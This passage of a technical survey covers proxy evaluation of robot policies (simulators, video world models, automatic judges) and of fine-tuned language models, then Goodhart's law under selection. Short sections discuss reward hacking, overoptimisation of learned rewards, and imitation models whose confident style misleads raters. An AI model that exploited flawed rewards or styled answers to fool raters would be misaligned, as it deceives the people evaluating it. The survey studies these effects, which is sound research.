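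The Octo-Base policy showed this sensitivity at picking up a can. It never succeeded with the original simulated arm, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured arms. The RT-1-X policy was less sensitive. To check whether this difference held on the real robot, Li and colleagues wrapped the robot's arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive. The simulator also predicted the effect of new table surfaces well. Plain colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while patterned surfaces lowered it by 25% and 24%.

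Inaccurate physics mattered less on these tasks. Varying the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the drawer's friction changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. The tasks mostly involve rigid objects, so these results provide little evidence about cloth, liquids or Cowling's soft felt ball.

### Reconstructed scenes

SIMPLER required people to find or build the objects and adjust their appearance. *SimFoundry* (2026) automates scene generation and, like SIMPLER, uses Pearson correlation and MMRV to compare the same policies in simulation and reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds rank correlation and treats the simulator as a tool for choosing the same model that real tests would favor.

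Pooling results across tasks can make a simulator look better than it is. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transferring skills from human demonstrations to robots, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. A simulator can get a high correlation on such a set by reproducing which tasks are hard, even if its results don't show which method is better.

Suppose four methods are tested on four tasks with average success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and within every task the methods score 9 points below average, 3 below, 3 above and 9 above. If a simulator gets the task averages right but ranks the methods backwards, the Pearson correlation over the 16 combinations is still 0.83. The error is visible when MMRV is calculated within each task, as *H2RBench* also does, because it comes out at 0.15 instead of 0.

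A carefully copied scene can also fail to predict real performance. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of policy on real demonstrations and tested them on a two-armed robot and in RoboTwin, a physics simulator with the same robot. They used SIMPLER's techniques to match the simulated images to real ones. Over three tasks, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged only 0.411, and the MMRV averaged 0.261. The simulator was a baseline for their own method, so they may have spent less effort on it than its supporters would have. Still, the result shows that SIMPLER's high correlations may not transfer to a new robot and set of tasks.

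### Rollouts in a learned video model

Some researchers replace the physics simulator with a world model, here a neural network trained to generate the camera images that would follow a robot's actions. Nobody has to build the objects or specify their friction. A closed-loop test works as follows:

1. The policy receives a real starting image and an instruction, and outputs a chunk of actions.
2. The video model receives the image and the actions, and generates the next frames.
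3. The policy receives the generated frames and outputs its next actions.
4. These steps repeat until the time limit, and then a person or another model watches the video and labels it a success or a failure.

An early version by Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used a vision-language model to label the videos. The world model reproduced the arm's movements well and preserved the ranking of the policies, but realistic interaction with objects remained difficult.

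WorldEval's video model takes an unusual input: the features inside the policy's network from which actions are calculated, instead of the final actions. Li, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a video model with 14 billion weights on 1,400 real robot trajectories and used Gemini 2.0 to label the results. They ran 40 rollouts per task, and over 1,000 real trials in total. On the three tasks also tested in RoboTwin, the video model's results had an average correlation of 0.942 with real success and an average MMRV of 0.044.

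With only four policies, each of these correlations is uncertain. The method could also benefit if the video model learns to recognise a policy and associate it with success or failure, without predicting the physics any better. This is possible because the internal features of different policies probably differ considerably. Testing a policy whose features were not used in the fine-tuning would rule out this shortcut.

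The way actions were encoded as input greatly affected the ranking. In a comparison by Li, Zhu and colleagues, scores from one standard encoding had a correlation of -0.862 with real success, so better policies tended to score worse. Scores from their own encoding had a correlation of 0.939 but an MMRV of 0.192, so they misordered at least one pair of policies whose real success rates differed by 19 points or more.

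*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports a larger closed-loop test. The team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video model on robot data to generate views from four cameras at once, given the robot's planned poses. They compared eight versions of one policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored the videos. The study includes more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

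The predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones and ranked the policies well, but were lower than the real rates. The system therefore seems better suited to choosing between versions of a policy than to deciding whether one is ready to deploy. Each generated rollout lasts only eight seconds, less than half the length of an average demonstration in Cowling's ball task.

The Gemini Robotics Team then tested conditions that the policies hadn't been trained for. They edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For their strongest policy, predicted and real success across these four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Four conditions are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the model correctly predicted that new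 objects would reduce success the most. In many of the generated failures, the policy reached for a familiar object instead of the one named in the instruction.

The videos can also reveal hazards without putting anyone at risk. In one, the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The policy behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team repeated the scenes with real props. Finding such a failure is useful even if the video model's overall success rates are inaccurate, because a single real test can confirm it.

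### Replaying recorded actions

Other studies give the video model the full sequence of actions at the start, so the policy doesn't respond to the generated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies this way. The policies came from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot evaluation, and each had run in the same 90 sessions. For each of the 540 runs, the video model received the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the generated video.

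*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) make similar comparisons, but people label the videos. *DreamTrue* checks its predictions against a physics simulator instead of a real robot.

| Study | Policies | Runs | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 540 | 0.96 | 2.4 points |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | 7 | 105 | 0.53 | 4.8 points |
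| *DreamTrue* | 4 | 240 | 0.94, over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | 7.1 points |

Tu and colleagues report the most impressive results, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The model missed only one real difference, scoring as equal two policies whose success counts differed by one. Even with only six policies, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.85 to almost 1.

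Replaying actions in a video model is easier than evaluating a new policy, because the actions come from a policy that was responding to what actually happened. If the gripper missed the ball and the policy reached again, the second reach in the action sequence is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the actions come from a real run, the developer also already knows the true outcome from that run. Replay is a good test of the video model, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict the outcomes of a policy that has never run on the robot.

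Success rates can also agree because opposite mistakes cancel. The percentages published for the skeleton-based model imply that only 9 of its 105 real runs succeeded. The generated videos reproduced 3 of those successes and showed success in 7 runs that had failed in reality. They therefore showed 10 successes in total, almost the same as the real number, although the model missed 6 of the 9 real successes. Because real success was rare, predicting that every policy would always fail would have given a mean error of 8.6 points, not hugely worse than the model's 4.8. Studies that compare matched runs should therefore report both the policies' overall success rates and how many individual outcomes agree.

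### Generated success after real failure

Video models often show a failed grasp as successful. In the *DreamTrue* comparison, the best-fit line for the baseline models' predictions was $q = 0.087 + 0.919S$. In the earlier formula, this makes $b$ about 0.09 and $a$ about 1, so a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%. *DreamTrue*'s own model, which was trained further on altered actions, almost removed this bias and reduced the mean error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

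This bias can change the ranking because it favours some kinds of failure. The video model may show the ball being lifted when a policy closes the gripper just beside it, but not when a policy never leaves its rest position. The first policy would then have a higher $b$ and could overtake a better policy whose failures are less ambiguous.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether world models can distinguish failed action sequences from successful ones. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and executed the altered actions to find out which ones failed. One of the models, Cosmos Policy, outputs a value for each action sequence, and Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

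After ordinary fine-tuning, the model predicted success for 80% of the 484 failures and 69% of the 1,196 successes in one group of simulated tasks. If those rates held for policy rollouts, a policy that always failed would score higher than one that always succeeded. The test used altered demonstrations instead of rollouts, so it doesn't measure the effect on actual policy rankings.

A likely cause is a shortage of failures in the training data. A model trained only on examples in which a closing gripper lifts the ball can predict them all without learning how the gripper's exact position matters. Xu and colleagues relate this to causal confusion in imitation learning.

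To fix this, they fine-tune the model on the altered actions paired with their true outcomes. Predicted success fell to 30% for failures and 62% for successes in the same group of tasks. The figure for failures was higher in three further training runs, bringing the average to 38%. Examples of different actions from the same starting point were particularly useful. They produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successful and failed actions, compared with 0.014 for the same number of failures collected by running a policy.

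Xu and colleagues compared each predicted final image of a real arm moving a cup with recordings of a success and a failure. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced an image closer to the success in 27 of 30 failed runs. The two models trained on altered actions did so in 10 and 12 of the 30.

A model can also reduce false predictions of success by predicting failure almost every time. In another group of simulated tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but also for fewer than 1% of successes. Researchers therefore need to check for missed successes as well as false ones.

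Tu and colleagues tried to teach their model about failure without recording any failure videos. They altered the actions from successful demonstrations and rewarded the model for generating videos that followed those actions and looked physically plausible. Before this training, a released cup could hang in the air in the generated videos. To measure how closely the videos followed the actions, they used another network to infer the actions from the video. The training reduced that network's error on failed runs from 0.376 to 0.336 and left its error on successful runs almost unchanged. They tested policy ranking only with the finished model, so it's unclear how much this training contributed to the high correlation.

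Contact between the gripper and an object is still hard to predict. The Gemini Robotics Team found that objects sometimes appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling something else, and that small objects were especially problematic. A few wrong pixels around the fingers can change the outcome while barely affecting the video's average quality, much as a few wrong actions at the moment of grasping barely affect average action error. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore evaluates seven world models on whether they preserve the relative outcomes of real policies, as well as whether their videos look plausible.

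### Automatic judges and real robots

A judge that mislabels some rollouts distorts success rates in the same way as an inaccurate simulator. In the earlier formula, $a$ is now the share of successes that the judge labels correctly, and $b$ is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose $a$ is 0.95 for two policies. The first succeeds 40% of the time and usually fails by dropping the ball just outside the basket, and the judge labels 30% of its failures as successes. The second succeeds 50% of the time and fails by never moving, which the judge always labels correctly. The measured success rates are 56% and 47.5%, so the worse policy appears better.

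Researchers can check a judge against human labels. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which tests three policies in closed loop inside several world models, does this on 48 real robot episodes, half of them successes and half failures. With a sample this small, if a judge labelled 44 episodes correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 80% to 98%. Accuracy on real recordings may also overstate accuracy on generated videos, where objects can blur, merge or disappear.

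An automatic judge can also score a real robot, which removes any doubt about the physics and images. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, built such a system for five tasks with WidowX arms, including opening a drawer and handling cloth. It has three learned or programmed parts:

- A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images of successes and failures, decides whether each rollout succeeded.
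- A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, returns the objects to their starting positions.
- Safety checks restart failed motors, repeat unsuccessful resets and call a person when needed.

Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. The system can then run about 500 rollouts a day, with around three interventions, and it cuts the time people spend supervising evaluation by more than 99%.

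Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval's success rates with those from human-run tests of the same policies. They report that the two correspond closely, and that SIMPLER and action error on held-out demonstrations agree less well with the human-run tests. They found that SIMPLER's rankings were inconsistent because its differences from reality affected some policies more than others. AutoEval avoids that problem but can be used only for the tasks and in the laboratories where someone has built it.

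At 500 rollouts per policy, the standard error of a success rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so mistakes by the judge can matter more than chance. For example, if $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.10, a policy that succeeds 30% of the time will appear to succeed 35.5% of the time, however many rollouts it has. A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct the measured rate $q$ by calculating

$$S = \frac{q - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.355 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 0.30.$$

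To estimate $a$ and $b$, a person must label a sample of successes and failures. That sample should come from the policy under test, because a new policy may fail in ways the judge detects less reliably.

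## Language models trained on demonstrations

Developers of language models use proxies mainly to reduce the work of judging answers. A model can produce an answer in seconds, but an expert may take much longer to check it. Robot rollouts, by contrast, are slow to run but usually easy to score, for example by checking whether a ball is in a basket.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on written demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a good response. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the correspondence with control. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the response so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy gives a probability to every possible token. Training minimises

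$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the demonstrator's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the demonstrator wrote before it. This is behaviour cloning with discrete actions, and the loss is the log loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. Its value on held-out demonstrations is an open-loop score, because the model always receives the demonstrator's earlier words. When the model writes its own answer, it receives its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

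The analogy is weaker because nothing outside the model responds while it writes a single answer, and because the next state is just the old text with one more token. A developer therefore knows the dynamics exactly and can sample the states the policy reaches without a robot. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such access to the dynamics can reduce distribution shift.

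Text also allows far more good answers than most robot tasks do. Of the customer prompts that OpenAI's contractors sorted, 45.6% were requests for generated text, such as a short story, and another 11.2% were requests for brainstorming. The loss on a story prompt measures how well the model predicts the story one person wrote.

### Rising loss and better answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, for 16 epochs (passes through the data). Validation loss began to worsen after one epoch, but further training improved both people's ratings of the answers and the score from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's rankings to predict which answer they would prefer.

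Ouyang and colleagues chose their final fine-tuned models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of people whose rankings were not in its training data 69.6% of the time. The people who ranked its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to predict individual choices more accurately.

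Harmless variation in wording can produce this pattern. Suppose that for nine tokens in ten, human writers choose between two equally good words and use each half the time. The tenth token states a fact. An early checkpoint assigns a probability of 50% to each word and 80% to the correct fact. A late checkpoint assigns 99% to one of the two words and 95% to the correct fact.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
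|---|---|---|
| Average loss on a free choice | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Loss on the fact | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Average loss over all ten tokens | 0.65 | 2.08 |
| Wrong facts | 20% | 5% |

The loss more than triples while the answers become more accurate. Loss and performance also rose together for Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent robot policies and on Kripner and Straka's simulated chess task.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a stronger version of the effect in models that write long chains of reasoning. They fine-tuned three models on worked solutions from more capable models and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Each comparison held the number of training updates fixed, so smaller datasets were repeated more times. With 51,200 updates, one pass over 51,200 examples gave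 Olmo3-7B an average accuracy of 17%, while 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%. Validation loss kept rising as the model memorised its training data.

Part of this gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues cut answers off at 30,000 tokens. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers within that limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. On the four-option science questions, training for one epoch on the largest dataset gave an accuracy of 11.5%, less than half the 25% expected from guessing. Held-out loss can't detect this failure because it is computed on recorded solutions, all of which end, just as it couldn't detect the initiation failure on Cowling's arm.

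Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training when the model's top prediction matches nearly every token in the training data. For Olmo3-7B, this training accuracy reached 100% at 32 epochs, and task accuracy then stayed between 38% and 39%. The signal was less precise for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its task accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs, when training accuracy was 96.1%, so waiting for 100% would have meant training for too long. By 128 epochs, training accuracy was 100% and task accuracy had fallen to 12.4%.

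On Cowling's arm, by contrast, a close fit to the training data went with low success. The language models probably learned most of what they needed in pretraining, while the arm needed demonstrations with the ball in more places. In another result that fits this explanation, Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Accuracies on one year's competition problems after 16 epochs were 40.0% and 37.3%, respectively. The incorrect solutions may also have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful.

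Stopping early can mislead in another way. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance on subjects outside the training data can fall at first, then recover and improve with longer training.

### Answers that sound right

If loss is a poor guide, a developer can ask people to compare models' answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how far such ratings can be trusted. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

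Targeted tests gave a very different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to varied requests | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad imitators also showed no improvement on tests of coding or general knowledge. They had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitator trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that confident, well-structured answers can deceive raters who lack expertise or time. Ratings from GPT-4, used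 as an automatic judge, showed the same trends as those from the crowd workers.

The comparison may exaggerate the conflict between the ratings and the benchmark scores for two reasons. The raters saw different prompts from those in the benchmarks, so the imitation models could have been good at everyday requests and bad at factual questions without misleading the raters. Natural Questions also requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that had learned to reply in full sentences could lose points for a correct fact. Gudibande and colleagues think a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks explains some of the declines. Having experts check the facts in the same 255 answers would measure the raters' mistakes more directly.

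Rewarding style is mainly a problem for text. Looking confident doesn't help a robot arm get the ball into the basket, although it might earn a higher score from a judge who sees only a video. The problem also affects reward models, because a network trained on people's rankings can learn to give high scores to whatever those people mistake for quality.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

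Many developers now fine-tune models to prepare them for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The score after reinforcement learning is then the relevant measure of success, and accuracy straight after fine-tuning becomes a proxy for it.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well a model's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning predicts its accuracy after reinforcement learning, using seven sets of math problems. For one group of Llama3-8B models, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two, or on only the shortest solutions, could raise accuracy after fine-tuning but lower it after reinforcement learning.

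They proposed two other predictors. One is loss on held-out solutions. The other is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If a model generates $n$ answers and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A hypothetical comparison shows why a large $k$ could help. Model A always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the others. Model B solves each of 80 problems 30% of the time and never solves the other 20. A is more accurate on a single attempt, at 40% against 24%. With 64 attempts per problem, A still solves 40% and B solves almost 80%. Reinforcement learning can make B's occasional successes more frequent, but it has no correct answers to reinforce on the 60 problems A never solves.

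The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
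| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit loss because, when models are trained on different kinds of solutions, the validation set resembles some models' training data more than others'. This affects the loss separately from how well the models learned. Pass@64 avoids this but requires generating at least 64 answers per problem, which still takes little compute compared with a reinforcement learning run, which took up to five days.

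These correlations cover only mathematics and two of the study's three models. Kang and colleagues excluded the third, Qwen3-4B, because its accuracy was about the same however they fine-tuned it, which leaves little variation to predict. In the first two rows, the number of examples could also explain both low loss and good final results, as it did on Cowling's arm. Comparing models trained on the same number of examples would show how much predictive value remains.

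Held-out loss was therefore informative here, though it had been a misleading guide to the immediate quality of InstructGPT's answers. A model that has settled on one way of answering may do well at once but leave fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to explore. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised baselines for 16 epochs, but trained the models that would go on to reinforcement learning for only 2. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend heavy repetition, but their experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, and that much repetition may be a bad choice before it. Some repetition seems safe, since Kang and colleagues found that two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

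### Agents that work over many steps

A language agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, for example by clicking and typing on a phone. Its environment does respond to its actions, so the analogy with a robot is much closer. No published study appears to compare the fine-tuning loss of such agents directly with the tasks they complete, but there is reason to expect a weak relationship. In the training data for *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each step contains an average of 210 tokens of reasoning before the action. If the action takes 40 tokens, reasoning accounts for 84% of the tokens in the loss, while the outcome may depend on the few that specify where to click. Yang and colleagues give the action tokens extra weight in training, much as Critical Interval MSE concentrates on the moments around a grasp.

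Researchers more often score agents by action matching, the share of recorded steps on which the agent chooses the demonstrated action. Yang and colleagues derive a bound that shows when this score is informative. Let $m$ be the agent's average probability of choosing the recorded action on recorded screens, and $v$ its probability of choosing a different action that would also advance the task. Suppose that, at any step, the agent is at most $\kappa$ times as likely to be in a given state as that state is to appear in the recordings. Then over $T$ steps

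$$S(\pi) \;\ge\; 1 - T\kappa\,(1 - m - v)$$

provided that every failed run contains at least one action that doesn't advance the task. On a ten-step task with $\kappa = 1$, an agent that matches 90% of recorded actions and is wrong on the other 10% has a guaranteed success rate of zero. An agent that matches only 70%, but chooses a valid alternative 29% of the time, has a guarantee of 90%. If $\kappa$ is 2, its guarantee falls to 80%. Action matching measures only $m$, so it can rank these two agents the wrong way round.

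One remedy is to list several acceptable actions for each step, as annotators did for the offline test of 100 computer tasks in *OpenCUA* (2025). Agents' step success rate on this test correlates positively with the share of live tasks they complete within 15 steps, and the relationship follows a power law. This pattern would arise if mistakes were independent and the agent couldn't undo them. In that case, raising the step success rate from 90% to 95% on a ten-step task would raise task success from 35% to 60%.

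Agents with more time can often recover from mistakes by closing a window they opened in error or going back a page. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently completed more tasks on live Chinese phone apps than in an offline test, where one mismatched step counts as failing the whole task.

Offline scores can also be too high, because recorded screens don't show the consequences of the agent's own mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) argues that this covariate shift is especially severe for agents that take many turns, such as those that write and repair software. It adapts DAgger by collecting training runs that the agent has partly generated, so that the expert's actions cover situations the agent gets into. A held-out set built the same way would probably be a better proxy than ordinary demonstrations, but it would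 need fresh runs whenever the agent changed enough to make different mistakes.

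## What happens when policies are selected by a proxy

Developers usually check a proxy on policies that weren't chosen for their proxy scores, then use it to pick the policies with the best scores. This selection can weaken the relationship between the proxy and task success that justified using the proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the narrower claim in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes".

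### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, which often occur together.

Regressional effects come from noise. If a lab runs each of its checkpoints 20 times in a simulator and keeps the one with the most successes, the winner is probably good but probably also lucky, so its true success rate will tend to be lower than its score.

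Extremal effects arise when the best proxy scores come from a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and task success no longer holds. For example, smoother policies might succeed more often in a lab's tests because jerky arms drop things, but a policy that never moves would get the best smoothness score without completing the task.

In the causal case, somebody improves the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. On Cowling's arm, more demonstrations lowered action error and raised success. A developer who noticed the correlation might lower the error more cheaply by giving the policy its previous action as an input, and get no extra success. (The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without saving lives are a medical example.)

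Adversarial effects arise only when there is a second party with different aims. For example, if a company pays operators for each demonstration that passes an automatic smoothness check, the operators may learn to avoid awkward corrections, even though a policy needs those corrections to learn how to recover from mistakes.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention, such as changing the training recipe to improve the score.

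### Proxies that were never valid

A bad result after selection doesn't show that selection broke the proxy, which may have been poor from the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests that when optimising such a proxy makes things worse, the result shouldn't count as reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a flawed objective.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly how true reward changes under best-of-$n$, a procedure that draws $n$ outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average true reward of a single output is 0.31. In one case, the proxy overrates some rare, poor outputs. As $n$ grows, true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always contains an overrated output. In the other case, the proxy overrates a common output, and true reward falls from the start.

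Validation loss on robomimic's tasks resembles the second proxy, because a developer using it could have chosen the worse checkpoint even when comparing only two, one early and one late.

A developer can tell the two cases apart by testing a few randomly chosen policies on the robot as well as the top scorers. If score and success are unrelated even in the random sample, the proxy was probably never valid for that decision. A weak correlation found only among the top scorers is harder to interpret. For example, if quality and score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, the correlation within the top-scoring tenth is only 0.38, although a higher score still predicts higher quality there.

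### The best of a hundred

In the regressional case, suppose a policy's true quality $Q$ is standard normal, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better. The proxy is $M = Q + Z$, where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise.

1. The largest of 100 independent standard normal values is 2.51 on average. A developer who could select on quality itself would get this.
2. The proxy has variance 2, so the best proxy score among 100 policies averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.55$.
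3. Quality and noise have equal variances, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. The expected quality of the winner is therefore $3.55 / 2 = 1.77$.

The developer loses 0.74 standard deviations compared with perfect selection, but still does much better than by choosing at random. The result is about as good as selecting on true quality from 16 policies. More generally, expected quality is the perfect-selection figure multiplied by

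$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}}.$$

Testing more candidates continues to improve true quality, though by less than the scores increase. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that with normal noise of this kind, true quality always rises with the proxy. If it eventually falls, something other than ordinary regression is causing the decline.

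Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects the winner's estimated quality but changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose success rates in a simulator average 50% across policies, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Policy A succeeds in 9 of 10 simulated rollouts and B in 80 of 100. Pulling each result towards the average in proportion to its noise gives about 69% for A and 77% for B, so B is the better choice.

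### Heavy-tailed noise

Heavy-tailed noise is usually small but occasionally enormous. As a simple approximation, suppose the proxy measures quality perfectly for 99% of policies, but a fault inflates the score of the other 1%. In a learned video model, for example, an unusual arm movement might make the ball appear in the basket. Suppose also that the faults are large, vary greatly in size and are unrelated to quality. If any candidate is faulty, a faulty one is selected, and on average it is no better than a randomly chosen policy. The chance that none of $n$ candidates is faulty is $0.99^n$.

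The table gives the expected true quality of the chosen policy, in standard deviations above the average.

| Candidates | Perfect selection | Normal noise | Rare large faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The occasionally faulty proxy is the better of the two when selecting from 25 candidates, but it is no better than random choice when selecting from 1,000. A small validation study would probably miss the problem, because a sample of ten policies will contain no faulty ones about 90% of the time. Capping the score doesn't help much, because a faulty policy with a simulated success rate of 100%, the maximum, still ranks above a sound one with 90%.

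El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that the tail of the error also matters when training a language model against a learned reward. If the reward's error is light-tailed, relaxing the limit on how far the model may change can make true utility arbitrarily high. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors.

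Selection can also backfire without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a language model's correct and incorrect answers, whose scores are normal with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-$n$ helps at first and then hurts. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

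$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3 instead, $n^\star$ is about 260. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether it is safe to choose from a few dozen candidates.

### Using up the held-out demonstrations

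Behaviour cloning already selects by a proxy, since training searches for the network weights with the lowest loss on the training demonstrations. For a regression policy such as ACT, that loss is action error itself. Low training error is weak evidence of skill, as Cowling's policies trained on the fewest demonstrations showed.

Held-out demonstrations are not used to train the policy, so any chance error in the held-out score is independent of training. That independence weakens once a developer uses the score to choose checkpoints and settings. Suppose a lab tries 20 settings with ten checkpoints each, and all 200 policies have a true action error of 5.00 degrees. If chance differences between held-out scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 degrees, the best of the 200 will show an error of about 4.73 degrees. This apparent 5% improvement would disappear on new recordings.

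This example exaggerates the problem, because all the policies are tested on the same held-out frames. An unusually awkward grasp by the operator in one recording raises every policy's error, so its effect mostly cancels out in the comparison. Checkpoints from the same run also make similar mistakes. But the number of frames overstates the amount of independent data, since Cowling's 13,372 held-out frames come from only 25 demonstrations and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

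The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. For $N$ scores with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on average, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles the bound. A developer who looks at the scores, redesigns the policy and looks again adds to the bias each time. Measuring the final policy once on a second held-out set removes the bias from the reported action error, but doesn't show whether action error predicts success.

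### Filtering demonstrations by quality

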